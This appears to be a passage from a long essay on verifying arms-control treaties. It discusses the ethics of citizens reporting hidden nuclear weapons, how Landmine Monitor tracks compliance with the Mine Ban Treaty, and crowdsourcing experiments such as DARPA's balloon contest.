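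Philippe and Mian see the clause mainly as a way for a government to show a change of heart. Ritchie similarly argues that the demand for near-perfect detection is a habit from the Cold War, when each side assumed the other would cheat. In his view, a state that gave up its bombs under this treaty would already have stopped valuing them and would want to cooperate. If he is right, the bottom row of the table is less frightening than it looks, because a government that sees no use for nuclear weapons has little reason to hide 350 of them. Rotblat's case for extra checks rests on the opposite assumption, that hidden bombs would still be worth having.

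Ritchie's argument is persuasive about the government that decides to disarm, but much less so about later governments, which may value the bomb again. A Rotblat clause would be most useful then. A government that wanted to rearm in secret would have to either repeal the law publicly, which would alert other countries, or leave it in force and risk an engineer obeying it by reporting the program.

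## Whether citizens may be asked to inform on their own government

A Rotblat clause would make it legal for an engineer to report a secret weapons programme, but that would not show that reporting is right or that a state may demand it of people who would rather keep quiet.

Suppose a democracy has joined a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons and contains such a clause. A technician maintains the dehumidifiers at an army depot. One night he enters a bunker for the first time to deal with a fault and finds 40 nuclear warheads, which he recognizes because he served in a missile unit before the treaty. He photographs the serial numbers, which inspectors could compare with his government's declaration. But he has signed a promise to keep the depot's secrets, and newspapers have reported for months, without proof, that a rival country has also kept some warheads.

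### Permission, right and duty

The technician has permission to report if doing so would not be wrong. He has a right to report if others must also leave him free to do it, so that the police may not arrest him for it and the army may not dismiss him for it. He has a moral duty to report if staying silent would be wrong, and a legal duty if the law requires him to speak.

Rotblat asked for the right and the duty together, but a country can have one without the other. Most democracies, for example, give citizens the right to vote and don't punish those who don't use it. *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption* (Delmas, 2014) notes that governments of all kinds urge people to report corruption, though the United States, Britain, Australia and China impose no general legal duty to do so. Delmas, a philosopher, thinks people can have a moral duty to report even where the law doesn't require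 it, but only under certain conditions.

### The case for reporting

Melman's claim that breaking the treaty is a crime against humanity rests on reasoning that runs roughly as follows:

1. The treaty protects everyone from mutual extermination.
2. A secret violation weakens that protection for everyone, including the violator's own citizens.
3. Whoever commits one therefore wrongs mankind, and not just the other governments that signed.
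4. No government is entitled to its citizens' silence about a wrong of that kind.

Melman leaves the fourth step unstated, but he needs it to get from the crime to the report. The third step stretches the usual meaning of "crimes against humanity". In the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, these were acts such as murdering, enslaving and deporting civilians, and 40 warheads in a bunker have not hurt anybody yet. They are closer to preparations for a mass murder, which most people would feel free to report. The second step is weaker, because it depends on what the rival is doing. If the rival has bombs too, the technician may believe that the hidden store protects his country, and he cannot tell from Melman's argument whether he is right.

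Rotblat argued that people are loyal to their families, professions and nations because groups keep their members safe, and that a larger group takes precedence because it can provide more safety. Since nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, he reasoned, the largest group is now mankind. He called loyalty to mankind an extension of loyalty to the nation, so a person could hold both, much as a patriot can still love his home town. He also warned that bullies, from the playground upwards, exploit codes of silence that keep their victims from telling.

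It is doubtful that people owe mankind a higher loyalty than their nation just because mankind is the larger group. A nation earns some of its claim to loyalty by running courts and an army that protect people, and mankind has neither. The technician also can't report to mankind itself, only to an inspectorate whose staff and member governments have interests of their own. Rotblat includes the Rosenbergs, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, among people punished for putting humanitarian needs above national law. Helping one government get the bomb is a poor model for reporting a violation to an international body.

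Still, the argument weakens the charge of disloyalty. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, points out that patriotism depends on a person's motives, and that a patriot may break the law for the country's sake. But patriots can also harm their country, so even if the technician loves his, it doesn't follow that he should report.

Rotblat's other argument needs no new loyalty. He remarked that a reporting law would simply underwrite an agreement that the government had made on its citizens' behalf. Spelled out, the argument is:

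1. A government may give up its own claim to keep something secret.
2. By accepting a treaty with a reporting clause, it gives up that claim for violations of the treaty.
3. A citizen who reports a violation to the inspectorate therefore takes nothing that the government is still entitled to keep.

This is the best of the three arguments, and it works even for a dictatorship, because a dictator can waive a claim to secrecy just as a parliament can. But it establishes less than Rotblat wanted. When a government gives up its claim to its citizens' silence, they may report, and if it also promises not to punish informants, they have a right to. Neither creates a duty to report, least of all for people who had no say in the treaty. The argument also holds only if the treaty includes the reporting clause, because a government that has promised only to disarm, as the members of the 2017 ban treaty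 have, has not agreed that its citizens may report it to foreigners.

### Treason and democratic authority

Without such a clause, the technician's report would look much like treason. Delmas discusses the legal scholar Youngjae Lee's view that treason and espionage are wrong because they undermine the institutions a state needs to protect itself. She separates traitors from whistleblowers, who challenge how the state uses its power instead of trying to weaken the state. The technician resembles both. He is challenging a secret decision, but if he succeeds, his country will lose 40 warheads and its rival will hear about it. His best answer to Lee is that his country had already publicly renounced those warheads.

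The political theorist Rahul Sagar raises a different difficulty in his book *Secrets and Leaks*. Elected leaders are responsible for deciding what a democracy keeps secret, and nobody elected the technician to overrule them. According to Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, Sagar wants leaking to remain illegal because no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. But he accepts that officials may sometimes be right to break that law. Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of the book, lists his five conditions. The disclosure must:

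- reveal an abuse of public authority
- rest on clear and convincing evidence
- pose no disproportionate threat to public safety
- be as limited as possible
- be public, so that people can see who made it

The technician can meet most of these. He has photographs, and he can send the bunker's location without describing how its guards work. Public safety is much harder, because he would have to judge what the rival might do once the warheads are gone, and his government probably knows more about that than he does. But the officials who hid the warheads have also overruled the legislature that approved the treaty and the voters who believe it is in force, so respect for democratic decisions counts at least as much against them as against him.

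*No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* (Boot 2018) is stricter about people who give state secrets to the public. Boot argues that the law can't forbid a disclosure and also grant a right to make it, and that courts which weigh the public's interest in knowing against its interest in secrecy do not really protect an individual right. He would prefer a legal defence for disclosures that turn out to be justified. His argument does not cover reports to official supervisory bodies, which many countries already protect. A Rotblat clause makes the inspectorate such a body, which removes the contradiction. The technician can then have a right to tell the inspectorate but no right to tell a newspaper, which is what Vanunu did.

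Boot also counts breaking a promise of secrecy as a wrong that needs justifying. Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, replies that one could just as well call whistleblowing right by default, and that both labels are mistakes. This dispute matters little in the technician's case, because his promise covered the depot's lawful secrets, and his government had already agreed that violations were not among them.

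If the inspectorate received his photographs and did nothing, the philosophers would disagree about what he should do next. Delmas thinks people who know of a serious wrong by a government have a duty to tell the public, even illegally, when the authorities cannot or will not stop it. Boot would allow him, at most, a defence in court if he went public.

### What informers do to trust

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 180,000 unofficial informers, about one for every 90 people in the country. After the files opened in 1992, some people learned that a close friend or husband had reported on them. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch later found that people in places that had had more informers trusted one another and their institutions less, long after the Stasi had gone.

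Stasi informers helped a government watch its citizens, while a technician who reports a treaty violation would help outsiders watch his government. The moral difference is large, but the effect on trust could be similar, because in both cases people don't know which of their colleagues might be informing. Supporters of citizen reporting want this distrust inside a secret weapons programme, since officials who can't trust their staff may decide not to cheat. But it does harm when it spreads to laboratories and factories that are doing nothing wrong.

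Rotblat admitted that reporting carries "the stigma of spying on one's colleagues", and expected the law to remove it. The law might remove the stigma, but scientists could still be spying on their colleagues. Critics of surveillance have good reason to worry about his proposed register of scientists, because it would collect information about thousands of innocent people to find a few guilty ones. A report about a bunker full of warheads does not involve this kind of mass collection.

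Older cases show that it matters what people are asked to report. Delmas describes how people in Nazi Germany denounced neighbours for listening to foreign radio or holding hands with a Jew, often to settle petty grievances. The Soviet Union set quotas for denunciations. Delmas argues that nobody can have a moral duty to report harmless conduct, even if it is illegal. A treaty would need to apply the same test, because Clark and Sohn's proposed duty to report "any information" about a violation could easily lead people to report a colleague's foreign friends.

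### When only one side's citizens speak

Melman conceded that Soviet citizens might not be able to help the inspectors. Suppose that the technician's country and its closed rival each hide some warheads, and that citizens have a 60 per cent chance of exposing the first store but only a 5 per cent chance of exposing the second. If the two chances are independent:

- only the open country's store comes to light: 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%
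- only the closed country's store comes to light: 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%
- both come to light: 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%
- neither comes to light: 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%

In 57 of the 62 cases where anything is discovered, only the open country loses its hidden warheads. A critic can argue that its citizens would then be disarming their own side, and that this helps the rival more than it helps mankind.

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is probably real. An honest government never faces this disadvantage, because it has no store for anyone to expose. If the technician's government believed that the rival was cheating, it could have demanded an inspection or left the treaty openly, but it chose to keep the store secret from its own public as well.

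The warheads are also less useful than they look while they stay secret, because a weapon can't deter people who don't know about it. The government could still reveal them if the rival tried blackmail, so the technician can't dismiss them as worthless. But he has only newspaper reports about the rival, while he has a photograph of what his own side has done. On that evidence it would be hard to call reporting a betrayal, though a conscientious man might understandably hesitate.

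### How much a duty can demand

The philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity. In CIO Wiki's summary, he thinks the point is less to prevent a wrong than to avoid taking part in it. This fits the technician well, because his machines keep the warheads in working order. A lorry driver who glimpsed the warheads through an open door would not be complicit, so on this view he would have no duty to report them. Complicity therefore supports a duty for insiders but not for the whole population, which is a problem for Melman and Rotblat, who wanted everyone to report.

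Delmas asks instead whether the authority receiving the report deserves it. The authority must be willing and able to act, and one sign of this is how well it protects informants. She says ordinary citizens can't have a moral duty to risk their lives to report a crime, but she accepts that civic duties can require large sacrifices, such as military service. A supporter of compulsory reporting might ask why a state that can send the technician to war can't require him to write a letter. One answer is that an informant may face his own country's police without the support a soldier gets from an army.

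Even in democracies, whistleblowers can suffer badly, and legal rights clearly don't guarantee them much protection. Oxford Political Review's *Breaking Ranks* (2026) reports that about four in five Australian public servants who blew the whistle described harassment, dismissal or disciplinary action afterwards. Fewer than one in 20 claims under Britain's whistleblower law succeed. The Australian figure could be too high, because people who suffered may be more likely to answer surveys.

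The usual advice to whistleblowers can make things worse. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* sets out the business ethicist Richard De George's rule that employees should tell their immediate supervisor first. That is sensible for a faulty product, but the technician's supervisor may be guarding the warheads and, once told, would have time to move them. Delmas also wants people to try lawful channels first, except where doing so would be useless. Under a Rotblat clause the inspectorate is itself a lawful channel, so the technician can go there directly.

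Delmas thinks undemocratic governments have at best a weak claim to their citizens' secrecy. The same technician in a dictatorship that shoots informants would therefore be more clearly permitted to report, but his duty to do so would be much weaker, because the inspectorate couldn't protect him. He would deserve admiration for reporting, but nobody could fairly blame him for staying silent.

### Rewards

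Rotblat thought reporting should come from a sense of moral obligation. Delmas replies, in effect, that motives affect how much praise people deserve but not whether they have a duty. The United States paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million for exposing a Swiss bank, and the payment did not make his information less useful.

Money creates a special problem in arms control, since a person who takes foreign money for military secrets looks like a spy. Szilard avoided this by making the accused government pay. If the payment depended on the size of the stockpile, a large prize could also tempt an informant to wait until the stockpile had grown. Compensation for a lost salary and pension is easier to defend, because it removes a penalty for doing the right thing and leaves the informant no richer than colleagues who stayed silent.

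### Anonymity

Sagar wants leakers to give their names so that the public can judge their motives. Aftergood notes that Sagar relaxes this requirement for gross wrongdoing, because well-meaning officials might otherwise say nothing. The case for requiring names is also weaker when inspectors can check the report themselves. If a technician reports warheads hidden in a bunker and inspectors find them there, it hardly matters whether he acted out of conscience or hatred of his commander.

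His commander deserves fairness too. Someone facing prison should be able to challenge the evidence, which is hard to do when the evidence is an unsigned letter. The letter could therefore be enough to start an inspection, but any conviction would have to rest on what the inspectors found.

### Penalties for silence

Silence can be a moral failing. *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that people can become complicit in a wrong by failing to speak when they owe it to others to do so. But a moral failing alone does not usually justify criminal punishment. In a dictatorship, a penalty for silence would leave the technician facing punishment whether or not they spoke.

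A duty to report would also spread informing. If a colleague saw a worker leave the bunker, she would know that he had committed a crime by not reporting it, and she might have to report him to protect herself. This is much closer to East Germany than a right to report is. The case for punishing the officials who signed the false declaration is far stronger, because they chose a post that carries responsibility for it.

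### Limits both sides could accept

Someone who thinks a government may secretly break any treaty for the nation's good will reject every form of citizen reporting. Most of the other objections concern how a scheme works, and a treaty could meet them with a few limits:

- **Subject.** The treaty lists the forbidden weapons, materials and work. The inspectorate refuses reports about people's opinions, friends or private lives, and sets no quotas.
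- **Recipient.** Reports go to the inspectorate and not to a rival government, as they would have under Portnoy's plan. Informants send only what inspectors need to find the violation.
- **Right and duty.** Everyone has a legal right to report. Only officials who are responsible for the country's declarations have a legal duty, and they can refuse to sign a false one.
- **Money.** Informants receive compensation for what they lose, after inspectors have confirmed the report.
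- **Routine.** Inspectors regularly interview staff at sensitive sites, so that speaking to them is normal. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within (2021)* similarly defends whistleblowing as an ordinary practice of institutions and not only as a last resort.
- **Reciprocity.** A government whose violation comes to light must give it up, but may demand a prompt inspection of any rival it suspects.

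Unequal compliance would remain the hardest problem, because inspectors might find nothing even if the rival were cheating. Melman suggested that early agreements might let governments keep existing weapons if they registered them. That would fall short of abolition, but a nervous government could then keep a small reserve without lying. The technician would find the same 40 warheads in the bunker but would have nothing to report, because they would already be registered and under an inspector's seal.

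## Campaign groups as treaty monitors since 1999

Private organizations have monitored the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty since it took effect in March 1999, although it has no provision asking citizens to report violations. They work mainly from public information, so governments did not have to change their secrecy laws and employees do not have to inform on their employers. Antipersonnel mines also suit this kind of monitoring because they explode when a person steps on or comes near them, and people in the area soon hear about the injury.

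### A treaty without inspectors

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. The negotiators created no inspectorate to check any of this. Each member reports on itself to the UN Secretary-General, first within 180 days of joining and then by 30 April every year.

A member that suspects another of a violation can send it a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, and the accused government has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the members can meet and vote to send up to nine experts on a fact-finding mission. No such mission went out in the treaty's first 25 years. A formal request looks like an accusation, and governments preferred to raise their doubts in private.

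The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private groups founded in 1992, pushed governments to negotiate a treaty banning landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for it. In June 1998 the campaign set up Landmine Monitor, whose first report ran to more than 1,000 pages and was ready for the first meeting of the treaty's members in May 1999. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the project the "de facto monitoring regime" for the treaty. That is the campaign's own description, but no official body does the same monitoring.

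### How the Monitor works

The Monitor's researchers start with government declarations, then add statements at treaty meetings, press reports, and information from mine clearance teams and people living near mined land. For the 2025 edition, more than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries. A team of 12 editors and researchers updated the country profiles and drafted the global chapters between January and October. Melman had planned a far larger force for the United States alone, though his inspectors would have searched factories.

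Some of the checking is simple arithmetic. The treaty lets members keep a few mines for training deminers. Sri Lanka reported keeping 7,339 for this purpose in 2023, and then reported using up 2,304 and still having 6,121 in 2024:

- 7,339 − 2,304 = 5,035 mines that should have been left
- 6,121 − 5,035 = 1,086 mines too many

The Monitor pointed out that Sri Lanka might have acquired more mines without reporting it. A clerical mistake would also explain the difference, but either way other members can use Sri Lanka's own figures to ask it a precise question.

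The researchers also question governments directly, including ones outside the treaty. In 2019 an official at Myanmar's defence ministry told them that the army laid mines around its positions where it had few troops. In 2014 China told them that it had fewer than five million mines, far below the Monitor's earlier estimate of 110 million. The Monitor published China's figure but warned that it did not know how China had counted, which matters because one container can hold many small mines.

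Conflicting accounts are harder to deal with. In Myanmar's civil war, news outlets close to the army and outlets close to the opposition each report mines laid by the other side, and very few incidents appear in both. The researchers therefore also looked at photographs of army-made mines that armed groups had captured. They found new photographs for every month from January 2022 to August 2025, from almost every part of the country. These also come from one side, but markings on a mine are easier to check than a villager's belief about who buried it.

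A committee of five organizations, together with the lead editors and campaign staff, reviews the Monitor's text before a final edit in October and November. The Monitor comes out just before or during the members' annual meeting, so an accused government has to answer in front of the other members or visibly avoid answering. ReliefWeb's *More Landmine Casualties Reported as Countries Convene for Ban Treaty Meeting* (2024) announced the 2024 edition days before a review conference in Cambodia, and Common Dreams reported that the 2025 edition came out as delegates gathered in Geneva. The Monitor also invites governments to send corrections.

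Its casualty figures can change a great deal during the year. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 people killed or injured in Myanmar during 2025. The final figure in November was 1,891, so the June count had missed about 60 per cent of the casualties. The figure for Syria, 1,602, did not change.

The 2026 edition came out on 24 November. It counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 of them died and 4,930 were injured. The researchers presumably could not establish the fate of the other 44. About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

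These totals are a poor measure of compliance with the treaty. They include people hurt by old shells and unexploded bombs, and neither Myanmar nor Syria is a member. To judge compliance, the Monitor has to establish who laid a mine and when.

### Three allegations against members

Yemen is the clearest case of a government admitting a violation. In 2013 journalists and human rights researchers reported that the Republican Guard had laid mines near the capital, Sanaa, during the 2011 uprising. That November the prime minister's office acknowledged a violation to the campaign and promised an investigation. The president whom the Guard had protected had left office by then, so his successors risked little by admitting it.

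In the autumn of 2022, after Ukraine's army retook the city of Izium from Russia, Human Rights Watch interviewed over 100 people there. It concluded in January 2023 that rockets had scattered small blast mines around Russian positions in the city during the occupation, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Each rocket of this type carries 312 mines. In March a UN commission of inquiry found that Ukrainian forces had probably used such mines. Photographs published that May showed rocket parts with handwriting in Ukrainian, and one inscription related to an organization in Kyiv.

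Human Rights Watch sits on the Monitor's review committee, so the Monitor's account of Izium does not independently confirm Human Rights Watch's. The UN commission's finding is better corroboration. The researchers are also more credible because they accused a country whose cause most of the Monitor's donors supported.

Ukraine promised to study the findings, and in June 2024 it told the other members that its security service had opened an investigation into "unidentified military personnel". By late 2025 it had reported no result. The United States had meanwhile sent it more antipersonnel mines, and in July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of the war. The treaty allows neither suspension nor withdrawal during an armed conflict. Switzerland decided that October to object, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals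 worst ever violations* (2025). The Monitor's 2026 edition found that Ukraine had been using mines, ABC News reported. The researchers had detected the violation and Ukraine had engaged with the treaty's compliance committee, but neither stopped the use of mines.

The third case shows how little the Monitor can do without access. On 16 July 2025, three Thai soldiers on patrol near the Cambodian border stepped on a mine. Thailand said the mine was newly laid and of a type it did not stock. Another explosion on 23 July injured five soldiers, and four days of fighting between the two countries followed. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying the mines and on 24 July sent the Secretary-General a formal request for clarification.

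Cambodia replied that the mines were old and that no credible independent investigation had taken place. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia looked at photographs and video for Reuters and judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. He did not accept that floodwater could have cleaned old mines and neatly reburied them. Cambodia answered the formal request in October, well after the 28-day deadline.

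The Monitor's 2025 edition described the Thai evidence and the Cambodian denial without deciding who was responsible. A year later, according to ABC News, the Monitor found evidence of new mine use in the border area but still could not identify who had laid the mines. A team of experts with access to both sides of the border might have settled the question in 2025. Private monitors can bring allegations to governments, but only governments can send the expert team that the treaty provides for.

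By late 2025, 94 members of the treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines between them, and only two, Greece and Ukraine, still had stocks past their deadlines. This good record is only weak evidence that fear of exposure by the Monitor deters violations, because most members had no wish to lay mines in the first place. A member with a strong military reason to break the ban is a better test. Ukraine had such a reason, and the prospect of a critical report did not deter it.

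### Monitors for other weapons

The campaign's researchers also monitor cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They have published Cluster Munition Monitor annually since 2010, when a treaty banning these weapons took effect. The method used for mines transfers easily because many of the small bombs fail to explode and lie on the ground, where villagers can find them and clearance teams can photograph them. As with mines, injuries are often the first evidence of these bombs.

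Geneva Call, a Swiss organization founded in 2000, invites armed groups that cannot join treaties between states to sign a "deed of commitment" to give up antipersonnel mines. More than 50 have signed. Signatories also agree to let Geneva Call visit and inspect the areas they control. In 2009 it used this right to send a team to the Philippines, after the army accused the Moro Islamic Liberation Front of using mines.

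Some rebels have given a private organization more access than governments have ever given Landmine Monitor. One reason may be that rebel movements want recognition, which governments already have, and a visit from foreign inspectors brings some. Access still depends on the group's goodwill and on permission from the government whose territory the inspectors have to cross.

A network called the BioWeapons Prevention Project started the BioWeapons Monitor in 2010, partly on the model of Landmine Monitor. It covered only a limited number of countries and lasted only a few years. It had no visible victims to document and no access to sites. It could list high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and published research, but all of these are dual use, so none is evidence of a weapon by itself. Even deaths would not necessarily have been clear evidence, since the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax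 outbreak was disputed for years.

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that also clears mines, has published the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor since 2018. The Monitor measures the conduct of every state, member or not, against the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Most of its findings concern open policies, such as relying on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, so they don't depend on counting victims of new use or entering weapons sites. Its warhead numbers draw on estimates by the Federation of American Scientists. The Monitor is useful for holding governments to what they say in public, but it would be of little use for finding a dozen hidden bombs.

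### Stockpiles and donors

Even Landmine Monitor has much less information about stockpiled mines than about mines that have been laid. Its figures for members' stockpiles come mostly from the members' own reports, and it has no right to inspect their warehouses. Ukraine has declared the same 3,364,433 mines every year since 2020. Nearly all of them belong to the family of small blast mines found in Izium, so if its forces did fire some in 2022, the declared figure should have fallen. Ukraine says it cannot take a proper inventory until Russian forces leave. The Monitor can publish the declared figure alongside the evidence from Izium, but it cannot check the figure by counting the remaining mines.

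The Monitor's researchers do not report from war zones, and it says it will not send them into danger. It learns about active front lines from other people, including soldiers who post videos of their own mines.

The Monitor also depends on the governments it watches for much of its money. The 2025 edition thanks nine treaty members, the United States and private donors. The American money was only for research on clearance, funding and the effects of mines, not for research on who uses, makes and transfers them. The same edition criticized the American transfers to Ukraine despite this donation, but a monitor with fewer donors might be more reluctant to criticize one of them. Mine clearance has the same weakness on a larger scale. Ruth Bottomley, who leads the Monitor's research on funding, warned that the field relied too heavily on a few donors and that the United States had frozen its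 funding that year (UN News, 2025).

The Monitor's parent organization is a campaign group, which gives the Monitor contacts in many countries and a reason to keep monitoring after governments lose interest. But an accused government can easily reply that its critics want a particular result. The best defence is to publish the sources for each finding, so that sceptics can check the photographs or letters without having to trust the campaign.

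### Withdrawals from the treaty

The treaty's largest recent losses had nothing to do with undetected cheating. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, citing a growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five gave the required six months' notice. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Although Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined, membership fell to 162.

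The military case for leaving was less settled than the ministers' statement implied. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces had argued that other weapons could do the job of antipersonnel mines more efficiently. His Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that December that the country had no current need to withdraw. Finland's armed forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical capability. The governments may have had newer military advice, or wanted to show voters and Russia that they were preparing for war.

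Better verification would not have addressed the concern of the states leaving the treaty. They were worried about Russia, which had never joined and whose use of mines was not in doubt. The Monitor itself had identified at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine that Russian forces had used in Ukraine. If anything, its evidence strengthened the argument for leaving, since it showed that a neighbour outside the treaty used mines on a large scale while members had given them up.

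The campaign tried to keep the five states in the treaty by other means. It presented a petition with over 80,000 signatures, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a statement of concern. At least 22 member governments also expressed concern. None of the five changed course. Overton (2026) reports in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* that by October 2026 Finland was planning to acquire a million mines. Finland had destroyed about that many after joining the treaty in 2012.

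A citizen's duty to report would have made no difference in Finland, because the government announced its decision publicly and followed the treaty's procedure. The notice period gave other members the kind of warning that Melman and Rotblat wanted from informants, but no way to change the government's decision.

One advantage of private monitoring is that it can continue after a state leaves the treaty. Finland no longer has to send the other members an annual report, and they can no longer formally request clarification from it. But the Monitor never needed Finland's consent, and it already follows Russia, China and the United States, which are not members. It can keep recording what Finland buys and where it says it will lay mines, as long as the Finnish press and parliament discuss this openly.

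## Phones, crowds and public data, 2009 to 2026

From about 2010, American officials and scientists wondered whether material like the soldiers' videos that Landmine Monitor uses could help verify arms treaties in general. Rotblat had wanted reports from people who knew about a violation, whereas the newer proposals relied on people with phones, who might record something important without understanding it.

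In a 2013 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the physicists Christopher Stubbs and Sidney Drell widened "societal verification" to include the combined activity of people on social networks. They called the whole field "public technical means", after the national technical means that governments own, and thought it was inevitable. The monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty was to have 337 installations, while tens of millions of people already carried a computer with sensors, satellite positioning and a wireless connection.

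### The balloon contest

Much of the optimism came from a contest held on 5 December 2009 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A government intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods, but a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

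The MIT team had heard about the contest only a few days earlier. It recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours, according to Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), in *Time Critical Social Mobilization*. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon and promised half to the finder, half of that to whoever had invited the finder, and so on up the chain. Tang and colleagues (2011), in *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, give an example in which Alice invites Bob, Bob invites Carol, and Carol invites Dave, who spots a balloon:

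- Dave gets $4,000 ÷ 2 = $2,000
- Carol gets $2,000 ÷ 2 = $1,000
- Bob gets $1,000 ÷ 2 = $500
- Alice gets $500 ÷ 2 = $250
- charity gets the remaining $250

Because each payment is half the one before, the total stays below $4,000 however long the chain grows. A flat $4,000 for the finder would have given people a reason to keep quiet, since every friend they told would have become a competitor. The scheme also let people abroad earn money if they invited someone who lived near a balloon. A finder could have cheated by inventing a friend who "invited" him and collecting $3,000, but Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had managed this.

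Most of the reports MIT received were false. Tang and colleagues count more than 200, of which 30 to 40 were accurate, while Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, count 186, of which 62 were true. Some came from rival teams, who sent faked photographs. The MIT team sorted the reports by hand, using three clues:

- People who had seen a real balloon described the place in slightly different ways, while hoaxers repeated the same wording.
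- One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address near Los Angeles.
- Faked photographs usually left out the DARPA official and banner beside each balloon, which DARPA had not announced in advance.

A team from several American universities instead relied mostly on what other people had posted. It found six balloons, five of them from public information. In one case, a rival team had accidentally published a sighting in Arizona and then tried to pass it off as one from another state. The university team's analysts worked out where the photographer probably lived and matched the picture to other photographs of a nearby park.

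### Five people in five cities

The State Department sponsored a harder contest, the Tag Challenge, on 31 March 2012. Teams had 12 hours to find and photograph five volunteers going about an ordinary day in New York, Washington, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. Their only lead was a photograph of each person, released at eight in the morning local time.

The winning team, which included veterans of the MIT balloon team, found three of the five. No other team found more than one. Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*, describe its offer of $500 to anyone who photographed a target, $100 to whoever had invited that person, and $1 for each of the first 2,000 recruits. If the team had found all five, this could have used up the whole $5,000 prize:

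- (5 × $500) + (5 × $100) + (2,000 × $1) = $5,000

The targets wore T-shirts with the contest's logo and made no effort to hide. The winners still missed the one in London, though some of them worked only an hour away. They had built a website and a phone app for sending in pictures, but the successful photographers preferred email. An inspectorate might see the same preference, because people with valuable information seem to want to contact a person.

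Sabotage was common. One rival used a Twitter name that closely resembled the organizers', and somebody sent the winners a suspicious program disguised as photographs. Saboteurs had done more damage in 2011, when DARPA asked teams to piece together shredded documents. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reports that coordinated attacks undid other people's work on the leading crowdsourced entry, which never finished.

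### Gottemoeller's proposals and the reports of 2014

Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START treaty with Russia and led the State Department's work on arms control, promoted these methods in speeches in 2011 and 2012. She proposed a "public verification challenge", in which a government would ask its citizens to use their phones to help show that it had no missiles hidden in the woods. She also imagined an app that used the motion sensors in tablets. A single tablet may shake because somebody bumped the table, but if hundreds shake at almost the same moment, their positions and timing can locate an earthquake or a nuclear test. Analysts might also search social media for reports of strange discharges near a chemical plant.

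Gottemoeller warned that governments might rig the challenges, that phones would not find a missile in a cave, and that participants might need protection from their own authorities. She wanted the methods to supplement existing verification, not replace it. A public challenge would be most convincing if international supervisors chose where people searched, because a cheating government could otherwise send them to the wrong places.

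In 2012 the State Department held a public contest for ideas on how crowds could support openness in arms control. Lovely Umayam, a graduate student, won first prize for Bombshelltoe, a website that taught people about nuclear issues through popular culture. The site might one day help readers recognize a violation, but it did not collect evidence.

NTI's 2014 report recommended that governments decide which agency should handle public data, begin talks on rules for using it in future treaties, and try using it with allies. The report also described how easily searches can go wrong, as when researchers looking for posts about Indian missile tests collected many about cricket. Phones are concentrated in cities, while the places that matter most to inspectors may be remote. Companies own much of the data and can cut off access at any time.

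JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, finished its study that October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON expected useful pictures and sensor readings to appear even if nobody asked for them. In 2008, people in the United States noticed a surge of text messages from China before the seismic waves of the Wenchuan earthquake reached American instruments. JASON urged the government to keep public data and analysis as open as possible. But it warned that eyewitnesses are unreliable and that repeated copies of one post count as a single source, so analysts need at least two independent sources. It also feared that a foreign government might treat a citizen with a sensor as a spy.

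The Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, had reached a similar view in January. It thought volunteers could cut the cost of studying satellite pictures of nuclear sites, but it warned that untrained analysts had already published major errors (quoted in Nextgov's *Stop Loose Nukes With Big Data and Crowdsourcing, Experts Urge*, 2014).

### What came into use

Engineers built something like Gottemoeller's shaking tablets. The University of California, Berkeley released an earthquake app called MyShake in 2016, and Google added earthquake detection to Android phones in 2020. Both warn people about earthquakes, and no arms treaty uses either. Phones also detect only fairly strong shaking nearby, and governments usually test bombs far from towns.

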